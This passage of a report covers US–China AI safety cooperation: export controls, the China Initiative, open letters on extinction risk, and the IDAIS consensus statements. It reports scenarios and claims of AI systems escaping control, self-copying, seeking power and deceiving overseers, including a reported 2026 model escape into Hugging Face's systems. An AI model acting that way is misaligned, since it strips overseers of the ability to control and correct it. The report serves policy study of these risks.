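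The most detailed published work is *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by the Brookings scholar Melanie Sisson, with replies from Kahl, Sun and Xiao. Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts it, a military platform acts, the action causes harm, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons that could also fail. Governments would like to deal with the most probable and most harmful crises first, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Sisson therefore suggests measuring instead how many foreseeable scenarios there are in which a type of system could cause a crisis, and how soon that system will be ready for use.

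Kahl proposes that the two armed forces notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems, exchange their principles for testing (but not code), and require a human to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea or in the air. Sun replies that in many systems that officially have a human in the loop, the human does little more than give formal approval, so each side would need to show that human control was real. Kahl explains that this is hard because a drone with AI software looks much like one without it from the outside, and an inspection close enough to tell them apart could expose military secrets. Most of the proposals therefore depend on the two governments trusting each other, which they do not.

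### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to counter Chinese threats to national security, according to the law firm Skadden (2022). The initiative made cases involving China a priority for prosecutors, who used existing laws against espionage, theft of trade secrets, fraud and false statements. Working with a Chinese university remained legal, but an academic who omitted a Chinese post or grant from a US funding application could now face a criminal charge. Previously, the university would probably have handled the matter.

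In the first three years of the Justice Department's China Initiative, prosecutors indicted about 20 academics based in the United States and charged only one with stealing secrets. The Wire China takes these figures from an investigation by MIT Technology Review, whose reporters used the department's announcements and court records, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. The count excludes people who lost jobs or grants without being charged. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial. The jury could not reach a verdict, and the judge later acquitted him.

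Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he defended his colleagues' motives but accepted that grouping the cases by country had made it look as if the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. Scientists had also told him that the prosecutions were creating a chilling atmosphere. He said his division would now supervise research cases itself and weigh evidence of intent and the connection to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected earlier disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution.

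However, Olsen did not drop the pending cases, as the public radio station WFDD (2022) reported. Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022) predicted that the more serious work would continue under another name. That was probably right about espionage, but for professors who had made mistakes on forms, more changed than the name.

### Export controls and visas

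The other restrictions came from the Commerce Department and the White House, and applied to goods, technology and travel.

| Date | Measure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Entity List: Huawei | Suppliers need a licence to send the company US goods, software or technology covered by export rules |
| October 2019 | Entity List: Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek, Yitu, Hikvision and three other companies, over surveillance in Xinjiang | The same |
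| May 2020 | Presidential proclamation on visas | Bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips | Suppliers need a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China |
| March 2025 | Entity List: BAAI | Suppliers need a licence, as for the companies listed in 2019 |

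The chip controls of 7 October 2022 were much broader than the Entity List because they applied to the whole country. A university laboratory studying AI safety needed a licence for the leading American chips, just as an arms manufacturer did. The original rule covered chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with slower versions for the Chinese market. The US government tightened the rule a year later and has revised the limits several times since.

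The listing of BAAI affected safety work more directly. Its 2019 principles and 2023 forum had made it one of the Chinese institutions that foreign safety researchers knew best. The Commerce Department listed it in a batch of dozens of organisations, many of them accused of helping China's military modernisation, and BAAI protested. BAAI could have both worked on safety and helped the military, since the 2017 plan had asked civilian laboratories and the defence industry to share their work.

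These export rules don't forbid conversation, and they don't cover published research or most basic research that scientists intend to publish. An American may read BAAI's papers, write one with its staff or speak at its conference, but may not send it controlled software or unpublished technical know-how without a licence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, spoke at BAAI's annual conference less than three months after the listing.

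Institutions are often more cautious than the law requires. After the Huawei listing in 2019, the IEEE, the engineers' association, stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Scientists protested, the Commerce Department clarified the rule, and the IEEE reversed its decision within days. Smaller universities without export lawyers may avoid listed partners altogether, and nobody tracks how many projects never start.

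### What happened to joint research

Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2023 has the best figures on US–China collaboration in AI, based on papers with authors at institutions in both countries. The annual number of these papers roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021. By the end, however, it had levelled off, rising only 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021, the slowest growth since 2010. The count ends before the chip controls, and the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation for the slowdown.

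The decline is clearer in biomedicine. *China Initiative Still Haunted*, an analysis of PubMed papers from 2014 to 2024, finds that US–China papers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have fallen significantly since 2019. The NIH began its own investigation of undisclosed foreign ties at about the same time as the China Initiative, and received 651 allegations. The decline could reflect those investigations, the pandemic or changes in funding, and the total alone does not show how much each contributed.

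Ruixue Jia and three colleagues addressed this problem in a 2024 PNAS article. They followed more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries. The pandemic disrupted both groups, but the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the others after the NIH investigations started, especially when the measure included how influential their papers were. This is better evidence that the investigations did some damage, though again in the life sciences.

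Fear may have spread well beyond the people under investigation. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities in the winter of 2021–22, just before the China Initiative ended. In the results, published in PNAS in 2023, 65 percent were worried about collaborating with China, and 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares could be lower.

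The State Department said in September 2020 that it had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, at a time when roughly 370,000 Chinese students were in the country. Refusals of new applicants probably mattered more. CSET estimated in 2021 that the policy could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began graduate courses in science and engineering each year. The estimate depended on assumptions about which Chinese universities consular officers would treat as military, because the government had not published a list.

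These figures all cover either science or AI as a whole. So few people work on AI safety in the two countries that a few cancelled trips could matter a great deal to the field without showing up in the figures.

### China's own limits on contact

Beijing also restricted contact. In 2018 the State Council ordered researchers with public funding to submit their data to official data centres before publishing it abroad. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, gave the authorities control over exports of data they consider important. In July 2023 a revised counter-espionage law extended the offence from state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security. That category is so broad that a foreign researcher cannot easily know what is safe to ask for. China's pandemic border controls, which lasted until January 2023, had already stopped most academic visits for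 almost three years.

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising the country's leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. The US measures rest on much the same reasoning.

Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that by September 2026 opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly had become increasingly limited. She wanted online platforms or meetings in third countries where experts could disagree openly without fearing that taking part would make their next trip harder. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has met that way for years, but it has the support of two institutions and two foundations, which a doctoral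 student with a question about another laboratory's safety tests does not have.

### Do the talks help a rival?

One objection to unofficial dialogues is that they give away secrets. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a guide to possible subjects for such meetings, warns that participants could disclose how advanced their country's offensive AI is. This is a real risk when former defence officials take part, and it is one reason to exchange testing principles but not code.

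Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argue that talks on AI safety also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They were referring to official talks, but the argument applies to unofficial ones too. It is a slightly uncomfortable defence of the talks, because Chinese security officials can use them to learn the same things about the US.

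Other sceptics suspect that China takes part in dialogues in the hope that Washington will hold back new restrictions while they last. Some Chinese participants have made remarks that these sceptics can cite. Xiao recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before official talks, and she told the Brookings audience in 2025 that more sanctions made the unofficial dialogue harder. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would prevent any exchange of talks for fewer restrictions by limiting official talks to shared technical risks and excluding export controls.

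R. David Edelman told Brookings in July 2026 that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, and pointed to worries on both sides about terrorists or criminals using AI for biological or cyber attacks. The participants do not claim to trust each other. Hass, who has taken part for seven years, admits that some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and says that progress comes in sudden steps. His claim about progress is hard to disprove, since a participant can always say that the next step is coming.

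If Beijing hoped to delay American restrictions through these meetings, as some suspect, it had very little success. The United States introduced its chip controls three years after the dialogue began, and put BAAI on the Entity List less than six weeks after the twelfth round.

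## Open letters and joint papers on catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

The people who met through Brookings and Tsinghua were mostly security specialists who talked in private. In 2023 a few Chinese scientists took a more exposed position by putting their names to public warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Foreign colleagues started all these letters and papers, but Chinese researchers had been writing about the idea in their own journals before 2023.

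### Warnings before ChatGPT

In *人工智能风险研究* (2020), Wang Yanyu, a historian of technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed making the study of AI risk its own academic field. This came two years after Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence. Wang expected ethical rules and corporate self-regulation to do little against the risks of strong AI, partly because of the belief that innovation should have no forbidden zones.

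*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which described catastrophe as the default result, went into much more technical detail. Its two senior coauthors were Huang Tiejun, who then ran BAAI, and Gao Wen. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, funded the work through a project on AI strategy and published it in its own journal, so officials were part of the intended audience.

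The paper gives three sources of danger. Engineers cannot explain how a complex model reaches its decisions, so they cannot tell whether something has distorted its purpose. Algorithms and hardware also fail in ways that their designers did not foresee, as when a European rocket launch failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store. Finally, an AGI with a will of its own could rewrite the rules of its development, perhaps far more efficiently than people could, and each improvement would speed up the next.

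Testing might not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues borrowed Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which people can control a system while it is weak but cannot be sure it will still obey once it surpasses them. Its good behaviour early in development is therefore poor evidence of what it will do later. Liu and colleagues proposed explicit rules to block wrong actions one at a time, and constant monitoring so that an outside mechanism could interrupt the system. They admitted that nobody could write rules for every situation. A system told to keep people smiling, for instance, might stimulate their facial muscles. Giving an AGI human values would be a better answer, but they thought it would be very hard to reproduce the way people acquire them.

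Much of this comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One recommendation, to explore how an AGI could develop "autonomous consciousness", fits badly with the rest because the authors had just listed this as a danger. They were asking China to prepare for AGI, not to hold back from it, and they complained that Chinese universities and companies paid little attention to AGI safety.

### The pause letter of March 2023

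The Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against the dangers of AI, released "Pause Giant AI Experiments" about two weeks after OpenAI launched its GPT-4 model. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that it had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The institute did not check signatures at first, and an early list included Xi Jinping, who had not signed.

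Zeng Yi signed the letter, according to MIRI. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported further support in mainland China and Hong Kong, though some practitioners accused the letter's organisers of sowing fear. One supporter was Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University. In remarks carried by Communications Today, he argued that ChatGPT had demolished the sceptics' old argument that AI could not outsmart people.

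Zeng's research centre also ran an anonymous online survey. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that 566 people had answered by 4 April and that 27.39 percent of them supported the pause, which put Zeng in the minority. About 92 percent already knew about very large AI models, so the sample was probably much better informed than the Chinese public.

A pause would have held back Chinese laboratories less than American ones. No Chinese company had a model as strong as GPT-4, so they could have used the six months to catch up. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, opposed the pause for this reason. Zeng had been writing about long-term risk since 2019 and probably meant what he signed, but his signature did not show whether he would ask Chinese laboratories to stop if they were ahead.

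### The statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported the next day that more than 370 people had signed, including three Chinese researchers, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan Xianyuan and Zeng.

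The names later displayed with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include nine people affiliated with institutions or businesses in mainland China, so that figure is too low for the later list.

| Signatory | Affiliation on the list |
|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Tsinghua University |
| Zeng Yi | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
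| Zhang Jianyi | Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute |
| Cai Hengjin | Wuhan University |
| Qin Hongwei | SenseTime |
| Zhang Hongyi | ByteDance (no location given) |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | HTC, as its China president |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI |

Two philosophers and a law professor at universities in Hong Kong also signed. Without Zhang Hongyi, who may have worked for ByteDance outside China, the mainland total would be eight.

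The most surprising affiliation among the signatories is the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, which belongs to the General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee and trains specialists in cryptography and secure communications. A professor there would have had reason to think carefully before joining an American campaign. A research director at SenseTime also signed, although the company had been on the US Entity List since 2019.

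The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists AI professors from Chinese universities among the notable groups of signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The displayed names also include no chief executive of a major Chinese AI company and nobody from Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese industry leaders joined the statement. This somewhat overstates the industry's representation, because Zhang Ya-Qin had left Baidu for Tsinghua, Graylin ran the Chinese business of a Taiwanese company, and the other two company employees were researchers.

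The sentence also committed its signatories to very little. It contained no policy proposals, so people who disagreed about pauses, regulation and export controls could all sign it. This helps explain why so many people who ran AI companies signed it, and it makes any one signature weak evidence of the signatory's detailed view of the risk.

### BAAI's conference and the Security Council

Ten days later, on 9 and 10 June, BAAI held its annual conference in Beijing. Concordia AI co-hosted a full-day forum there on safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend (Zhou, Ng and Tse, *The State of AI Safety in China*, 2024). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to work on alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI, gave the closing talk.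 Yann LeCun of Meta, who thinks the fear of extinction is mistaken, also spoke.

The forum, held at a leading state-backed laboratory, presented the subject to Chinese students and engineers who might work on it. The letters had not reached them, and signing an English-language statement mattered mainly to foreigners and to the signatory.

In July Zeng took the warning to the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI, chaired by Britain. A footnote in Singer and colleagues dates the meeting to 18 October 2023, but MIRI cites the Chinese UN mission's record of a meeting with the same title on 18 July, and a text of Zeng's speech published on 19 July by the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper. July is correct, because the speech was in print three months before the October date.

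Zeng told the Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. For the long term, he argued that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them and might need decades to find one. He suggested that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI and peace. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to stop it at critical moments, though he did not mention extinction in the passages that MIRI quotes. Zeng spoke as an expert, while Zhang spoke for the government. Their similar remarks show that Zeng's concern about control was acceptable to Beijing, but not that the government shared his estimate of the danger.

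### "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

The fullest argument that Chinese scientists endorsed in these years is in a joint paper, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which first appeared online in October 2023. *Science* published a revised version, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", in May 2024. Four of its 25 authors worked in China: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. Yoshua Bengio and Hinton were the first two authors.

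"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says that companies are spending heavily to build general systems that can plan and act on their own, and that they might succeed in the 2020s or 2030s. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people approve of, but people can approve of a wrong answer, especially when the work is too difficult for them to check. A system with the wrong goals could win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to other servers. By the time anyone noticed, it might be too late to stop it. The paper calls this "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", and warns separately about people who use capable systems for large-scale harm.

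They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to protect employees who reveal dangers and to require developers to register the most advanced models and report incidents. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm, instead of leaving regulators to prove that it is dangerous. Some rules would take effect automatically once a model showed a specified dangerous ability. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and even halt it.

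The case holds even without a firm date or a high probability of disaster, as long as the chance is worth taking seriously and preparation takes years. Someone confident that autonomous systems are many decades away would still have reason to fund research, but much less reason to spend a third of the budget on it now.

The spending proposal reached the Chinese debate. According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, Chinese experts had barely discussed a minimum share for safety before. By spring 2024, Zhang Ya-Qin, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, had publicly supported minimum shares of between 10 and 20 percent. Zhang Ya-Qin's figure was lower than the third proposed in the international paper he had coauthored. Coauthors often accept a number they would not have chosen, so his name on the paper is better evidence that he supported a minimum share than that he supported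 a third.

Ni Xingjun, an executive at the financial technology company Ant Group, claimed that nearly 20 percent of the technical staff on its large-model team already worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse could not verify this, and "ethics" can include much work unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### From warnings to prohibitions, 2025 and 2026

Later letters contained greater demands. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual high-level meetings, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, which are specific behaviours or capabilities that must never be allowed. Chinese participants Fu Ying and Xue Lan had helped develop the idea at an IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where they agreed on five red lines with Western scientists.

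A month later the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in", according to the text reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reports that more than 700 people backed the call at its launch on 22 October. The number soon passed 50,000. Supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump and a fierce opponent of the Chinese Communist Party.

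Zeng supported the call, arguing that nobody had solid evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe. His position was more demanding than it had been in March 2023. A six-month pause would have given Chinese laboratories time to catch up, but an open-ended ban would apply to them as well, and by late 2025 some were building internationally competitive models.

He made the same argument to an American political audience on 29 April 2026, when he and Xue joined a discussion chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist David Krueger also spoke. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue leads, the four agreed that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and not distant science fiction. In remarks quoted by MIRI, Xue complained that the many regional and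 bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and did not work as well as they should.

The most recent letter is narrower than the earlier ones. On 13 October 2026, about 400 researchers from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They wanted developers to accept independent oversight and to keep such models isolated from outside networks at first. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents and eventually publish it. That summer, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

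Neither Reuters nor BetaKit names a Chinese signatory, but this is weak evidence that Chinese scientists stayed away. Both name only a few people, and BetaKit, a Canadian outlet, concentrates on the nearly 70 Canadians. Either way, Chinese laboratories would have difficulty with a public register, because China's counter-espionage law covers data that bear on national security, which could easily include a detailed account of how a model broke into other computers.

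### Doubters and people who did not sign

Chinese scientists had argued about AGI among themselves well before the letters. Liu and colleagues summarise an exchange from 2018 to 2020 in which several senior figures were sceptical. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, thought existing methods had basic flaws and real AI was still far away. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected autonomous intelligence to take decades because the unsolved problems were fundamentally mathematical.

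Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, wrote in 2018 that mainstream researchers were not working towards AGI, and he advised them not to start because of the dangers. Huang Tiejun replied that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence and that people should not confine themselves to narrow systems. Zhou was more doubtful than Huang that AGI was coming, but he was also more willing to forgo it because of the risk. His position is closer to the superintelligence statement of 2025 than anything Huang proposed.

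The success of large language models weakened the argument that AGI was too distant to discuss. Yet in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University describes scholars as still divided about superintelligence, with philosophers, social scientists and natural scientists each defining the problem differently. One proposed solution is a "scientist AI", which would explain the world but not pursue goals in it. Bengio is its best-known advocate, but Yang reports that many regard it as too idealistic.

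Officials had a different reason for caution about the letters. The science minister, Yin Hejun, wrote that AI was central to competition between the great powers and that "development is the greatest security". He also wanted equal emphasis on development and governance. But a Chinese scientist who asked for a halt to research, rather than just more safety work, would have been contradicting him.

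This makes it hard to use the lists to measure opinion. The extinction statement and the *Science* paper together include 12 people based in mainland China, or 11 without Zhang Hongyi, and the same few appear in later events. Zhou, Ng and Tse describe the experts who reached agreement with foreign scholars as a small but influential group. One of the three, Brian Tse, belongs to that group, and their organisation, Concordia AI, has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They disclose the fees, and their description is hardly exaggerated in their own favour.

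The best-known signatories do not seem to have lost their official standing by signing. In 2025 Singer and colleagues described Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, and Zeng as a member of the national expert committee on AI governance. The party evidently tolerated warnings about extinction from people it trusted. Whether it would have tolerated them from a junior researcher is unknown, so a cautious one would have had reason not to sign.

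Scientists could also make the argument in China without signing anything, to audiences much closer to political power than the readers of an American open letter. Gao Wen, who coauthored the 2021 paper, is not among the displayed signatories of the extinction statement and did not coauthor the *Science* paper. But in November and December 2023, he wrote two articles for newspapers run by the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. He raised the possibility that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for controllable, aligned systems. Zhu Songchun, who directs another state-backed AI institute in Beijing, spoke about loss of control to delegates of the country's top political advisory body. An engineer on a legal affairs committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, wrote that loss of control could threaten humanity's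 existence.

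## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists spend a few days together and agree on a joint statement. They did this five times between October 2023 and April 2026, twice in China. By contrast, the Chinese scientists who signed the open letters of 2023 were mostly adding their names to texts that foreigners had drafted.

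### How a meeting works

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, runs the series. In 2024 the forum was a project of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

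*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own account of the series, says that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but does not name its donors. Company employees do take part, and signatories have included the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a researcher at Anthropic. The Safe AI Forum usually co-hosts the dialogues. Its partner in Venice was the Berggruen Institute, which also helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Its partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean.

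Judging by who has signed, the organisers invite senior computer scientists first, then scholars of AI policy, some younger safety researchers and a few executives and former politicians. The Beijing meeting followed the usual order. On the first day, participants compared research plans and possible regulations, and agreed on a statement. On the second day, senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined them to hear it, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

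Participants do not have to sign the statements. More than 20 experts attended the first meeting and only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute for AI industry research that Zhang founded. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the scientists in London drafted and signed their statement over three days. The statement contains well over a thousand words of detailed measures, so someone probably prepared a draft before the meeting.

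The table shows the signatories who worked in mainland China. For the first four meetings, it follows the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, but adds Zhang Ya-Qin to the Venice signatories. The Venice list omits him, but the organisers mark him as a signatory elsewhere.

| Meeting | Signatories working in mainland China |
|---|---|
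| Oxford, 18–20 October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang (BAAI) |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | The same four, plus Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI), Yang Yaodong (Peking University), Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital) |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Fu, Xue, Wang, Yang Yaodong, plus Tang Jie (Zhipu AI), He Tianxing (Tsinghua), Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
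| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu, Xue, Tian Tian, He, Lu, plus Brian Tse (Concordia AI), Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Fudan University), Xu Wei (Tsinghua), Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory), Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Wei Kai and Hu Naying (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are the two whom Tsinghua names |

### Oxford: registration, audits and a third of the budget

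The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and released its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces it in English and Chinese. The signatories feared that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. They concluded that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades".

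They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres, track accidents and make developers submit to independent audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines and require operators to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in the same proportion. The joint paper "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", published that month, contained the same figure. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Bengio had signed both, so the two texts are not independent support for it.

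The demand to shut down every copy is hard to enforce for open models, which anyone can download and run. No government can recall a file from thousands of private computers. The signatories evidently saw part of the problem, because they wanted registration to cover open-source copies and modified versions too. Chinese companies later relied on open releases far more than their main American rivals did, so such a rule would now affect them heavily.

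### The Beijing red lines

In Oxford, the scientists called for red lines but did not define any. Five months later, at a meeting in Beijing mainly about how to develop AGI safely, they defined five. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the list as incomplete and open to later additions.

1. Copying and self-improvement. A system should be unable to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to this and help with it. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
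2. Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories did not define "unduly".
3. Weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
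5. Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross, or is likely to cross, any of the other four lines.

The fifth line, on deception, is needed to enforce the other four, because a regulator who is wrong about a model's abilities cannot enforce limits on them. The line on power-seeking covers what a model does, so a company can train a model not to seek power and then watch its behavior. The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid the ability itself, even in a model that never uses it. A model that writes and runs software well enough to be useful may have much of the ability needed for a cyberattack, so the fourth line could rule out products that companies very much want to sell.

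For enforcement, the signatories proposed that each country register its most powerful models and large training runs, and adopt rules that matched a global standard. An international audit would check those rules, and countries that failed it would lose access to global markets. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a State Council adviser, both signed. In 2019, Xue's committee had wanted any international framework to fully respect each country's principles and practices, which is hard to reconcile with foreign auditors judging Chinese law.

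The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but do not name the officials. The Financial Times, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit official endorsement. That is reasonable, since a meeting of this kind could hardly take place in Beijing without permission, but allowing a discussion of red lines falls well short of promising to observe them.

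Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and signatory, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines. His remark is good evidence that participants did not divide by nationality. It is weaker evidence of agreement among scientists in general, because people who think the fear of AGI is mistaken have little reason to attend.

### Venice: who would enforce the lines

The third meeting, in September 2024, covered enforcement. Fu, Xue and Zeng Yi joined remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). On the second day, the scientists presented their proposals to former Irish president Mary Robinson and other policy experts, including the chair of the committee that writes European technical standards for AI.

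IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. The first is for each country to have an authority that can detect and respond to serious AI incidents, and for an international body to bring these authorities together. They would agree on how to register models and report incidents, on "tripwires" that trigger a response, and on a global contingency plan. The second is a safety assurance system that requires developers to make a case that their most capable models are safe before releasing them. The third is a set of global funds for research on safety and verification, financed by many governments and philanthropists so that no single funder controls the results.

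Verification means checking that a claim about an AI system is true without having to trust whoever makes it. The signatories hoped that states could eventually use it on each other, for example to confirm that a rival had declared all its large training runs. They suggested outside auditors, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They argued that trusted verification had made agreements between hostile states possible before.

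Chip mechanisms have since run into the mistrust they are supposed to overcome. In July 2025, after American politicians proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold to China. A device that lets foreigners count a country's computers can look much like a back door. The signatories had recognised that the two countries would have to develop and test such methods together, but their governments have not done so.

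The tech news site Futurism found the Venice statement detailed about remedies but vague about the risks and how they might arise. This is fair, since the scientists named loss of control and malicious use and then moved straight on to institutions. An official who doubted the danger would not have found an argument for it there, though readers who already accepted it didn't need one.

### Shanghai: evidence of deception

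Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Russell and others met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 for the fourth meeting, which was about AI systems that deceive people. The resulting text, often called the Shanghai Consensus, concerns the alignment and human control of advanced AI. Its signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. At the Beijing meeting sixteen months earlier, they had treated deception as something to prevent, but in Shanghai they described it as something researchers had observed.

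They had three demands, according to the organisers' account:

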